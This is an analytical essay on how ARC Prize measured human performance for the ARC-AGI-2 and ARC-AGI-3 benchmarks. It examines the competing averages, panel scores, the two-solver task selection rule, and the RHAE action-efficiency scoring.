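Some of the candidate tasks were new and others were left over from earlier versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize prepared more than it needed because it expected to discard many. In a May 2025 post about the study, Chollet and colleagues reported 1,417 tasks. The paper reports test pairs rather than tasks, with 1,848 pairs and 13,405 attempts, or about 26 attempts per session.

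In that count, an attempt is any view of a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds, whether or not the person submitted an answer. Someone who gave up after six seconds is therefore recorded as having failed. Under the two-attempt rule, by contrast, an attempt is a submitted answer.

### How one study produced several averages

Participants solved the puzzle in 8,277 of the 13,405 views, or 62%. This is the simplest average, but it includes tasks that ARC Prize later dropped because fewer than two people had solved them. Excluding those tasks raises the average, possibly by a lot. For example, if 300 of the test pairs had seven views each and no solutions, dropping them would raise the average from 62% to 73%.

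The paper reports that, for the puzzles that remained, an average of 75% of the people who tried each test pair solved it, and the average person solved 66% of the tasks they tried.

| Average | What it averages | Puzzles covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (launch table) | not explained | semi-private evaluation set, according to a note under the table |
| 62% (paper) | all views | all candidate test pairs, including those later dropped |
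| 66% (paper) | each person's share of tasks solved | tasks left after selection |
| 66% (repository) | not explained | apparently the public evaluation set |
| 75% (paper) | each test pair's share of successful people | test pairs left after selection |
| about 53% or lower (outside estimate) | solvers per task, divided by nine or ten people | semi-private evaluation set |

A small example shows how the method of averaging can matter this much. Suppose ten people try task A and four solve it. Two of those four also try task B, and both solve it.

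- There are 12 views and six solutions, so the average over views is 50%.
- Task A has a success rate of 40% and task B has 100%, so the average over tasks is 70%.
- Four people solved everything they tried and six solved nothing, so the average over people is 40%.

All three averages are correct. The average over tasks is the highest because task B, which only two people tried, counts as much as task A.

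ARC Prize's selection rule would have produced many tasks like task B if some candidates had few testers. A task that only two people tried could stay in the benchmark only if both had some success with it, while a task that ten people tried could stay even if eight failed. Tasks kept in the benchmark after few people tried them would therefore tend to have high success rates, which would raise an average over tasks or test pairs.

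The 75% probably also includes easy puzzles that don't count toward AI scores. Chollet and colleagues put tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set, and they describe the 75% as covering the final ARC-AGI-2 test pairs, without limiting it to the evaluation sets. The 75% is therefore a poor baseline for an AI system's score on an evaluation set.

ARC Prize published the launch table's 60% on 24 March 2025, but testing continued until May, so the figure can't include the last sessions. It may be an early version of one of the later averages. According to the note under the table, the figure is for the semi-private set, but the same note gives the wrong number of attempts for the ARC-AGI-1 average.

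In the repository, ARC Prize gives an average of 66% "on these tasks" directly after describing the public evaluation set. This is the published average most clearly linked to a particular evaluation set, although "these tasks" could also include the training tasks mentioned just before that set.

An average also depends on whether it counts test pairs or whole tasks. The 62% and 75% averages count test pairs. The paper's 66% refers to tasks, but the paper does not say whether a partly solved task earned any credit.

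### Is the semi-private average 53% or 66%?

ARC Prize scores commercial AI models on the semi-private set, so the human average on that set would be the most useful one for comparison. ARC Prize must have calculated it, because Chollet and colleagues used the share of people who fully solved each task to match the three evaluation sets for difficulty. But the paper doesn't give the sets' averages.

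The outside estimate of about 53% comes from a chart in the paper that shows how many people solved each puzzle. On the semi-private set, an average of about 4.8 people solved each one. In the May 2025 post, Chollet and colleagues wrote that about nine or ten people on average had tried each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%.

Nine or ten people per task is probably too high. The figure seems to come from dividing 13,405 views by 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5. But the views are of test pairs, so someone who tried both test pairs of a two-pair task counts twice. The average could be 9.5 people per task only if almost nobody tried a second test pair, and about a third of the tasks had one. Dividing the views by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives 7.3 people per test pair.

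ARC Prize's later description also fits poorly with the higher number. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each task. If ten was the maximum, the average could be nine or ten only if nearly every task had close to ten testers.

With 7.3 people per test pair, 4.8 solvers is 66%, the same as the average in the repository. The paper's 75% also fits 7.3 people per pair better than 9.5. The public training tasks in the chart have about 6.4 solvers each, which raises the average for all the charted puzzles to roughly 5.6. That is 77% of 7.3 people, but only 59% of 9.5.

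This calculation may give too high a figure, because the tasks that survived selection may have had more testers than the ones ARC Prize dropped. Each extra tester was another chance to find a second solver. If the surviving tasks had eight testers on average, 4.8 solvers would be 60%, and with nine testers it would be 53%. The true average for the evaluation sets is therefore most likely between 60% and 66%, although 53% is possible.

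ARC Prize has put human testing data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models. Dividing the number of people who solved each of the 120 public evaluation tasks by the number who tried it would give a better estimate of the average person's score than reading the chart. The estimate should also hold for the semi-private set to within about a percentage point.

### Harder puzzles

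Even at 66%, the average participant failed a third of the tasks on a benchmark its makers call easy for people. One reason is that many of the tasks are hard. At the launch, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans" as the first version. But in the paper, Chollet and colleagues write that they wanted a wider range of difficulty because very able people had found ARC-AGI-1 too easy, and that every task in the new version takes some deliberate thought.

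Many of the tasks combine several rules. In one, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In another, they have to give each shape the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. A person who misses one of these steps gets the whole grid wrong.

Larger grids also leave more room for slips. The ARC-AGI-2 study doesn't separate slips from failures to find the rule, but *ARCANA* gives a rough idea of how common slips can be on similar puzzles. Its participants averaged 69% overall, including 10.6 percentage points for answers that were correct except for what the researchers judged to be typos. Those answers would all be wrong under ARC-AGI's scoring.

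To keep ARC-AGI-2 from being too hard, ARC Prize mainly relied on dropping tasks that fewer than two people could solve. This removed puzzles that almost nobody can do, but left in puzzles that most people fail.

### Puzzles with more than one reasonable answer

Some failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. If a task's examples fit two rules equally well, a person can reason perfectly and still submit the wrong grid. ARC Prize acknowledges that it allows a second attempt partly for such cases.

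A second attempt at an ambiguous task helps only if the person thinks of the other rule. Even someone who sees every possibility can run out of attempts. If three answers are equally good and only one counts, two guesses succeed two times out of three. That happens to match the 66% average, but ambiguity could explain the whole average only if every task had three equally good answers and people made no other mistakes, and nobody has shown anything close to that.

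ARC Prize says its human testing makes it more confident in these tasks than in those of ARC-AGI-1. Two outside testers also completed every task in the evaluation sets, and an additional reviewer had to solve tasks that ARC Prize examined internally. These checks are good evidence that the intended answers make sense, since two people are very unlikely to produce the same large grid by luck, but they don't rule out other answers that make just as much sense. Comparing people's wrong answers would be a better test for that. If many people who failed a task submitted the same grid, the task is probably ambiguous or has a tempting wrong rule, while if their grids were all different, they were more likely confused or careless.

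### Did the pay encourage people to skip?

Participants had a fixed amount of time and a large supply of puzzles, so they could earn more by leaving a hard one and looking for an easier one. The average session produced 16 solved test pairs. At about 1.3 test pairs per task and $5 per solved task, that is roughly 12 tasks and $60 in bonuses over 90 minutes, or about 67 cents a minute. Spending five more minutes on a difficult puzzle would therefore cost about $3.30 in bonuses from other puzzles, which would make sense only with at least a two-in-three chance of earning the $5.

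The bonus worked out at about $40 an hour on top of the attendance fee, so participants had a much stronger reason to try than the MTurk workers, who stood to gain an average of 20 cents from solving one more task. But a person trying hard to earn money in a 90-minute session may still give up on puzzles they could have solved with ten minutes' thought.

The timing data show little sign of rapid skipping. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all views and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so failures must typically have taken slightly longer than successes, with a median of at least about 2.3 minutes. Some people may still have given up after three minutes on a puzzle that needed ten.

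Chollet and colleagues also report that most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, and occasionally returned to one they hadn't solved. People who solved more tasks per minute also tended to solve a larger share of the tasks they tried. If quick skipping had been the main way to earn more, the fastest earners should have failed more tasks. This is weak evidence against skipping as the main strategy, though, because among people working at the same pace, those who solve a larger share of their tasks also solve more per minute.

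Two studies of ARC-AGI-1 give some idea of how people behave when they are stuck. Ahn and colleagues found that people studied harder puzzles for longer before starting their answers (a strong correlation of 0.69). *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used data that LeGris and colleagues had collected from MTurk workers, and found that people spent slightly less time on puzzles they got wrong than on those they got right (an effect size of −0.10). AI reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, produced more text when they were wrong.

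The two findings are compatible, since people slow down when a puzzle looks hard, but some of those who can't see the answer stop trying. The effect among the MTurk workers was small, and neither group was paid like ARC Prize's participants, so these experiments can't show how much skipping lowered the ARC-AGI-2 average. A direct test would give some people a fixed list of tasks with no time limit and others the same tasks under the original 90-minute arrangement.

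Skipping matters less for the claim ARC Prize emphasises most, that people can solve the tasks without training, because lack of effort can only make tasks look harder than they are. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues draw only this conclusion from the study and don't mention an average. ARC Prize kept nearly the same arrangement for its ARC-AGI-3 study, with 90-minute sessions, about $130 for attending and $5 for each game solved.

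### Can "the average human" do these tasks?

Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in the Scientific American interview *AI's Achilles Heel* that "the average human can do these tasks" while AI still struggles with them. Later in the interview, he gave the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 66%.

The two statements are consistent if the first means that an average person can do most of the tasks. Every estimate supports that, although 53% would barely count as most. If the first statement means that an average person can do all of the tasks, the 66% figure contradicts it.

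It could also mean that most people can solve each task, but neither the selection rule nor the average guarantees this. The rule required only two solvers out of ten. And if half the tasks had a success rate of 90% and half had 42%, the average would be 66%, but most people would fail each of the harder tasks.

Kamradt may have meant what people could do with enough time and effort, which a 90-minute paid session doesn't measure. People surely failed some puzzles because they made careless mistakes or gave up too early. But the study can't show how many, so it doesn't establish that a typical participant could have solved the remaining third.

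The headline's "Puzzles Humans Solve in Seconds" doesn't fit ARC-AGI-2 well either. Kamradt himself estimated a minute or two in the interview, and the median successful solution took 2.2 minutes.

"Average human" is also a generous description of the sample. The participants came from a range of professions, but they were all people who were willing to sign up and could get to the test venue. ARC Prize doesn't report weighting the results to match the wider population. People who are uncomfortable with computers were probably less likely to register and less likely to do well, so the average for all adults may be lower than the participants' average.

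Kamradt also told Scientific American that the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct answer to every task, but this describes a panel's performance rather than the average person's.

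## What a panel score of 100% measures

A panel score counts a task as solved if at least one member of the group solved it, or at least two in ARC Prize's stricter version. A task that two people solved and eight failed therefore adds as much to the score as one that all ten solved.

A panel can score higher than any of its members. LeGris and colleagues had about ten MTurk workers try each public evaluation task in ARC-AGI-1 and found a panel score of 98.8%, compared with an average score of 64.2%.

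| Attempts allowed | Evaluation set, average | Evaluation set, panel | Training set, average | Training set, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% | 59.9% | 96.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% | 76.2% | 98.8% |

Two extra attempts raise the average score on the evaluation set by 16 points but the panel score by only three. With three attempts, the two sets have the same panel score, even though the average score is 12 points lower on the evaluation set. Each set had five tasks that nobody solved, so together people solved 790 of the 800 tasks. A panel score this close to 100% is a poor guide to how hard a test is for the people taking it.

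### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose that each person has the same chance *p* of solving a task and that *n* people try it independently. Each person fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person solves the task is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For at least two solvers, one also has to subtract the chance that exactly one person succeeds:

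1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At least one person therefore solves it about 89% of the time. The chance that exactly one person solves it is about 27%, and the chance that two or more do is about 62%.

| Share of people who can solve the task | At least one solver in ten | At least two solvers in ten |
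|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

A panel of ten would score 97% on a test made up entirely of tasks that seven people in ten fail, because a task counts as solved if any member solves it. The score also depends on the size of the panel, since adding a person can raise it but never lower it. For this reason, LeGris and colleagues consider their own result an underestimate of what people can do. They expect that if 1,000 people had tried each task instead of ten, some of the ten tasks that nobody solved would have been solved.

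### Why real panels fall short of the formula

At the average success rate of 64.2%, the formula predicts that ten people would all fail about one task in 29,000. A set of 400 tasks should almost never include one that nobody solved, but LeGris and colleagues found five.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and they aren't. In the extreme case, everyone can solve 64 of the 100 tasks and nobody can solve the other 36. The average and the panel score are then both 64%, no matter how many people are on the panel. Extra people help only on tasks that some people solve and others don't. On a real test with the same average, the panel score falls between 64% and the formula's prediction.

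Success rates vary widely across the evaluation tasks, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Only about ten people tried each task, so some of this variation is chance. Without the chance part, the standard deviation is about 18 points. The middle column below uses a smooth curve (a beta distribution) with that spread and the same average as the observed rates.

| Evaluation tasks, out of 400 | If all were equally hard | If difficulty varied along the curve | Actual |
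|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody solved | 0.01 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone who tried solved | 5 | 31 | 22 |

The curve underestimates how many tasks nobody solved and overestimates how many everyone solved, but both estimates are closer to the actual numbers than those that assume equal difficulty. It also roughly estimates how a panel's score rises with its size, from 64% for one person to 84% for two, 92% for three, 97% for five and over 99% for ten.

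The five evaluation tasks that nobody in a group of about ten solved may still be solvable, as LeGris and colleagues note. If one person in ten can solve a task, a random group of ten people will all fail it about 35% of the time.

### A score fixed in advance

LeGris and colleagues tested existing tasks and kept them all, so their panel could have scored below 100%. Before calculating the panel score for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize dropped every candidate task that fewer than two people had solved. This rule guaranteed a score of 100%, so the score is not a finding about people's ability.

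Chollet and colleagues wrote in their May 2025 post that the rejected tasks were very difficult and might one day form a harder benchmark, which they jokingly called "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme!" The same participants and test sessions would give a human score of 0% on that benchmark under the same "at least 2 humans" count.

The entry rule is also slightly looser than the 100% suggests. Chollet and colleagues write in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that a task advanced if at least two participants each solved "one or more" of its test pairs within two attempts. A task with two test pairs could therefore qualify if one person solved only the first and another solved only the second, even though nobody solved the whole task. This can't happen with the 68% of candidate tasks that had a single test pair, but it leaves some doubt about the rest. ARC Prize's benchmark page has a stricter-sounding version, in which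 at least two people solved each evaluation task.

The 100% also can't cover the whole benchmark. ARC Prize left tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 training set out of the human tests, and according to the paper, not all the public training tasks were fully tested on people. On the benchmark page, Chollet and colleagues list the two-solver condition only for the three evaluation sets. Those are the sets that matter for AI scores, but in its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) made the claim for every ARC-AGI-2 task.

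A two-solver rule lets in some very hard tasks by luck. If one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed and the task will enter the benchmark. The tasks that enter this way would look easier than they are, because an average of 26% of their nine testers would have solved them, although the true rate is 11%.

Whether a task passes also depends on how many people test it. If half of people can solve a task, at least two of ten testers will solve it 99% of the time, but two testers will both solve it only 25% of the time.

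Because of this luck, a new panel would probably score below 100% on the same tasks. Suppose the candidates included 80 tasks that half of people can solve and 40 that one in five can solve. After a screen with ten people, about 79 of the easier tasks and 25 of the harder ones would remain, and the first panel's score on them would be 100% by definition. In a second panel of ten, at least two people would solve each of about 78 easier tasks and 16 harder ones, for a score of 90%. ARC Prize hasn't published a repeat test like this. It would make the panel score a real measurement, because the score could fall below 100%.

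ARC Prize kept the two-solver standard for ARC-AGI-3. It reports that every game was beaten by at least two people out of about ten, and typically by five or more.

### What two solvers prove

The entry rule establishes that untrained people can solve the evaluation tasks, or at least part of each one, as Chollet and colleagues conclude in *ARC Prize 2025*. One person's success shows that a task is possible, no matter how many others fail. Lucky guesses are not a serious concern, since even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways. Requiring two solvers further guards against flukes and recording errors.

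The case is stronger because of who solved the tasks. LeGris and colleagues contrast their randomly assigned online workers with AI researchers or highly educated academics, whose success would be weaker evidence of what ordinary people can do. ARC Prize's participants were members of the public, so their success is also stronger evidence than that of specialists would be.

If an AI system fails a task that no person has solved, the task itself may be at fault. That explanation is much less likely if two people have solved the task, although the task could still be ambiguous.

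The rule doesn't show that anyone could solve a whole evaluation set. The ARC-AGI-2 paper does say that "two independent human testers completed every task" in the three sets, which could mean that two people each worked through all 360 tasks. At the typical pace of the other participants, that would have taken each of them about 19 hours. But the sentence refers to a chart of how many participants solved each puzzle, so it may only mean that every task had two solvers, not necessarily the same two. The paper gives no individual scores for any pair who worked through all 360 tasks.

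### When the group has to choose

A panel score also relies on an answer key, which a real group wouldn't have. The scorers check every answer against the key and give the panel credit if any answer is right. LeGris and colleagues write that if you contact ten random people on the internet, at least one will be able to solve any given ARC problem. That is nearly true of their tasks, but someone who collected the ten answers without the key would still have to work out which one to trust.

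The simplest way to choose an answer is by vote, where the most common one wins. Voting works better when people who get a task wrong make different mistakes. If three people out of ten find the right grid and the other seven submit seven different wrong ones, the right grid wins with three votes. But if four of the seven submit the same wrong grid, that grid wins instead.

LeGris and colleagues found that people submitted a wider variety of wrong answers on harder tasks. For each task, they divided the number of different wrong grids by the number of grids submitted. This ratio rose as the success rate fell, with a correlation of −0.88 on the evaluation set and −0.81 on the training set.

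Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if nine out of ten submitted grids are correct, at most one in ten can be a distinct wrong grid. For most of the study, the software also stopped workers from submitting the same wrong grid twice, so someone who failed three times added three different ones. Still, the ratio could not have risen so steadily with difficulty if most people who failed a hard task had made the same mistakes.

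Voting works better when people make different errors. In the best case, no two people submit the same wrong grid, so the right answer wins whenever at least two people find it. The formula for at least two solvers then also gives the vote's success rate. On a task that 30% of people can solve, a vote among ten people would be right 85% of the time. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, over 90% of the 800 tasks had at least three solvers, so a vote under these ideal conditions would score above 90%. This estimate is optimistic because the workers had three attempts and learned after each one whether they were right.

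However, people sometimes agree on a wrong answer. Ahn and colleagues looked for wrong grids that at least five of their 220 MTurk workers had submitted on the first attempt, and found many in some tasks. In one task that involved completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer, but more gave one of three shared wrong answers. If no single wrong answer had more than 54 votes, the right answer could still win a plurality vote, but a group that required a majority would reach no decision.

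In another task, solvers had to find every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured cells and turn it green. Two wrong grids came up repeatedly, and most people who submitted them built them about as directly as others built the correct one. These people seem to have settled on the wrong rule early, so asking how sure they were might not have helped the group much.

These two findings are compatible. A mistake that one person in ten makes will appear about 22 times in a group of 220, but it has only a 26% chance of appearing more than once in a group of ten. Wrong answers from a small group can therefore look scattered even when some mistakes are fairly common. The tasks also differ, since Ahn and colleagues used only tasks from the training set.

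No published study appears to report how a human crowd would score on ARC-AGI by voting, but the results from Ahn and colleagues allow a lower limit for their 75 tasks. At least 12.3% of the workers solved each task on the first attempt, so the panel score from first attempts alone is 100%. On 59 of the tasks, at least half of the workers were right, so no wrong answer could get more votes than the right one. Barring an exact tie, a vote of the whole group would therefore get all 59 right and score at least 78.7%, compared with 100% for the panel. The exact voting score depends on how often workers gave the same wrong answer on the other 16 tasks.

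A score for the evaluation tasks should be easy to calculate, because LeGris and colleagues have released every grid their participants submitted. Counting only each participant's first answer would give a vote among about ten people on each of the 400 tasks.

A group that could talk would probably do better than one that only voted. Someone who has found the rule can show the others that it reproduces every example output, and people with a wrong rule may notice that theirs doesn't. The group's score would then be closer to the panel score, although whoever found the rule would still have to persuade the others.

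### A panel of people against one AI system

AI systems that produce many candidate answers also have to choose which ones to submit. Greenblatt's system based on GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs per task and used a vote among them to select its answers. It received no credit for a correct answer that lost the vote, whereas a human panel receives credit even when most members give a different answer.

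A human panel gets more attempts than a single AI system, which is one reason to object when their scores appear side by side. Ten people with two attempts each can submit up to 20 answers per test input, while an AI system can submit two. ARC Prize wrote in its launch post that the two-attempt limit for human testers "matches the rules we hold for AI", which is true for each person but not for the panel as a whole. Under equal rules, the AI score would also pool the results of several systems, or of many runs of one system, and count a task as solved if any of them got it right.

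The choice of human baseline can change the gap considerably. With two attempts, Greenblatt's system scored 42.0% on the public evaluation set, 56 points behind the panel of MTurk workers but only 18 behind the average worker. LeGris and colleagues also counted 225 tasks that only people had solved and two that only the system had solved. Those counts compare one system with everyone who tried each task.

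Pooling can raise AI scores just as much. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks. A panel score, which counts every task solved by at least one entry, would have been 49%.

Pooling many runs of a single AI system might help less than pooling people. If each run has an independent 20% chance of solving each task, ten runs will together solve about 89% of the tasks, but if every run solves the same 20%, the total stays at 20%. Runs of the same model may tend to fail on the same tasks because they share the same training, whereas ten strangers have different backgrounds. A panel of different AI systems would be more comparable to a panel of people, but even those systems might fail on the same tasks if developers had trained them on similar data.

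The reply to this objection is that a panel score of 100% shows only that every puzzle is fair to use. It isn't meant to rank test-takers, so an AI panel doesn't need to match it. Chollet and colleagues also treated the pooled AI result from 2020 as information about the tasks. They took the 49% as a sign that nearly half of the tasks might be vulnerable to brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of possible rules, rather than as a measure of how capable the programs were. When they built ARC-AGI-2, they removed from the evaluation sets every task that the 2020 entries had solved.

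The reply is sound but limited. It fits what ARC Prize concludes from the human study in its technical reports, but not the launch table, which lists 100% for people in the same column as 4% for an early version of o3. Readers will naturally take the two percentages as scores on the same scale. ARC Prize's benchmark page also describes the human data as "a solid benchmark for human performance", which is a claim about people as well as the puzzles.

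The selection of tasks makes the two numbers even harder to compare. A task could enter the evaluation sets only if two people had solved it, which guarantees the human panel its full score. Tasks that a program had solved in 2020 were removed, but this probably has little effect on current AI scores because those programs were much simpler than today's models. Both rules make sense if the aim is to find things that people can do and machines can't.

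LeGris and colleagues suggest that their panel score could be a challenging goal for AI, as expert play once was in chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess champion is one person who plays every move. To match the 98.8% on the evaluation set, an AI system would have to do as well as a panel of 946 people that gets credit for a task if any member solves it. That would be impressive, but a system that scored 90% might already be better than almost every individual on the panel.

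## The median player's action count on ARC-AGI-3

To get full marks on an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player has to finish it in few actions. An action is a key press or click sent to the game. Thinking does not count as an action, whether a person or a model does it.

ARC Prize explained the reasoning behind this in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), after the public and AI developers had tried some early games. Players spend some actions finding out how a game works and others carrying out a plan. Someone who understands the rules quickly needs few of either. A program that presses buttons more or less at random may eventually complete a level, but only after a huge number of actions. The program that won the preview competition completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, and a score based only on completed levels would not show this inefficiency.

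Only a player's first try at a game counts. Persistent people who replayed the early games got their action counts down to the theoretical minimum, but these counts reflected memory of the solution rather than efficient learning. Over 1,200 people played the preview online, but ARC Prize couldn't be sure that their first recorded game was their first, because they could have played anonymously before logging in. It therefore decided to take its human counts from a controlled study.

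### The San Francisco sessions

ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco, in small sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the participants were members of the public. The sessions were the same length as in that study, and the pay was nearly the same. Participants had one try at each game. ARC Prize prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. They could restart the current level at any time but couldn't return to earlier ones. Nobody told them the test was related to AI.

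*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's post about the human data, published in the same month, reports 458. Neither explains the difference. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of some people who rushed through games with little effort. That would account for the gap if there were 28 of them, but the paper doesn't give their number. The two counts could also cover different dates. The difference has little effect on the scores, because the human action count for a level depends on the ten or so people who tried that game.

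Even "ten or so" testers per game is approximate. According to the paper, exactly ten people tested each game, but its total of 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games averages about seven per game. Games that ARC Prize dropped early may have had fewer testers, and the total excludes plays of 30 actions or fewer. Of the 25 public games, 24 have between 10 and 15 recorded plays each, and one has 54.

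Participants were paid for finishing games, regardless of how many actions they took. In a timed session, they could earn more by trying things quickly than by stopping to save a move. Some people restarted levels they had already worked out so they could finish them more efficiently, but the human counts probably still include moves that a more careful player would have avoided. Those extra moves make the counts easier for an AI system to match.

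As in the earlier study, people could earn more by leaving a difficult game for a new one. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones, so time limits on individual games can't explain most failures. People may have given up early more often than on ARC-AGI-2, where they typically spent slightly longer on the puzzles they failed than on those they solved.

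### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that an AI system completes, the scorer divides the human action count, *h*, by the AI's action count, *a*, and squares the result. It limits the level score to 1.15:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A level the AI doesn't complete scores zero. The scorer averages the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

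| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 36.7% on this game. It gets this score despite completing four of the five levels and matching the human count on two. Its RHAE for the whole benchmark is the unweighted average of its game scores.

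A game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In this example, an AI that completed only the first four levels would score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it took.

Squaring greatly lowers the scores of players who take many extra actions. Without it, the AI in the example would score 46.7%. ARC Prize chose the square because it thought half marks were too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. A player who takes 20% more actions than the human count scores 69% for the level, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%.

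Later levels carry more weight because a player can sometimes pass the easy first level by luck, while later levels combine everything the player has learned. The paper's example has five levels, but the public games have between six and ten, so the final level carries 29% of the weight in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level game.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because long levels would otherwise dominate the score. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize scored total actions over the whole game instead, taking 10% more actions on level 6 would lower the score as much as doubling the number of actions on level 1.

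### Where the 1.15 cap applies

The paper's text limits a level score to 115%, but its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, supports the 115% limit. Papers by researchers who have used or examined the official scorer, including *Workspace Optimization* (2026), *OPINE-World* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026), describe it the same way.

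An AI system therefore gets the maximum score for a level once it takes about 7% fewer actions than the human count, whereas the paper's equation would require 13% fewer.

The choice also affects how far a fast level can make up for a slow one. Suppose an AI gets the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. The extra 15% on those levels, which have a combined weight of 10, is worth 1.5 points and offsets a score of 70% on level 5. The AI could therefore take about 20% more actions than the human count on level 5 and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's equation, it could take 68% more. Either way, as *Witness* (2026) points out, speed on one level can never make up for failing to solve another.

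### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human action count for each level came from the second-best player, and the score for a level was capped at 100%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize had left out the best player to avoid measuring AI against an unusual performance. ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap to 115% on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

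ARC Prize said it changed the human count because luck could affect it. In at least one level, players couldn't tell from the start which route was shortest, and a wrong early choice could make the minimum number of actions impossible to reach, however well they played afterwards. If the second-best player had guessed right, their count would set a standard that good reasoning alone might not meet. ARC Prize raised the limit because a player could beat the human count by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

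ARC Prize uses the "upper median". It ranks everyone who completed a level from fewest actions to most and takes the middle person, or whichever of the middle two used more actions if the number of people is even. With four or five people, that is third place, and with ten it is sixth. When only two or three people completed a level, it is second place, so the old and new rules pick the same person.

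Under the new rules, four of the five people who finished the game re86 scored 100%, and the fifth scored 89%. When five people complete a level, the human count is the third-lowest action count, so two of the five must have used more actions than that on the last level, unless there was a tie. At least one of those two still scored 100%, presumably by using fewer actions than the human count on earlier levels. ARC Prize says a 100% score means matching or beating the human count on every level, but that is slightly too strong.

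According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. An increase that small is plausible for the AI systems of the time, which scored close to zero, but surprising for people. If the median player needs 25% more actions than the second-best, someone who matches the median on every level would have scored 64% under the old rules and 100% under the new ones. The half-point may be an average over the scorecards developers had submitted, most of which presumably had very low scores, but ARC Prize doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

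Outsiders can't easily check the effect, because ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* finds that the total published human count for those games rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. Switching from the second-best player to the median could cause such a rise, but so could harder levels. Changes to the games must explain at least part of the pattern, because the human counts for two games fell substantially, and switching to the median of the same plays can't lower a count.

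### The people the median leaves out

Players who never complete a level have no action count for it, so they can't affect its median. This excludes many players on the later levels. In ARC Prize's table of results for the 25 public games, 145 of the 342 plays (42%) reached the end of the game. One game with a low completion rate accounts for 54 of those 342 plays, and giving every game equal weight raises the average to 45%.

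Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried the hardest did. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the environments therefore describes the panel's combined result rather than a typical person's.

Players completed just under two-thirds of the levels in the public games but finished fewer than half of the games, since failing any level ends a player's progress. The ARC-AGI-3 paper counts 1,614 completed levels, and there would have been about 2,540 if every player had finished every game.

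The median becomes more demanding as fewer people finish a game. For five of the public games, the table below shows where the player who sets the human count on the last level would rank among everyone who tried the game, assuming that ARC Prize used the plays it released.

| Game | Finished / tried | Rank of the player who sets the last level's count |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 6th of 10 |
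| tr87 | 6 of 12 | 4th of 12 |
| re86 | 5 of 11 | 3rd of 11 |
| g50t | 3 of 14 | 2nd of 14 |
| bp35 | 2 of 14 | 2nd of 14 |

This person is close to the middle of the whole group only in r11l. In g50t, 12 of the 14 players either took more actions on the last level or never completed it. By the same calculation, about 27% of plays across all 25 games matched or beat the human count on the last level, not counting ties. "Median player" accurately describes the person in the middle of the finishers, but most people who started the game did worse.

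The median is also less stable when few people finish. In bp35, the slower of two finishers sets the standard for the last level. An AI that took 120 actions would score 25% on that level if this person needed 60, but 100% if they had wandered around and needed 120. A larger group of testers would make such swings less likely, especially on the last levels, which carry the most weight.

ARC Prize takes the median action count separately for each level, so a different player may set the standard each time, and no single person has to have matched it throughout a game. The medians for early levels include people who later got stuck. If those people tended to be slow from the start, the standard on early levels is more lenient, which would help explain how four of the five people who finished re86 could score 100%.

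### What an average tester would score

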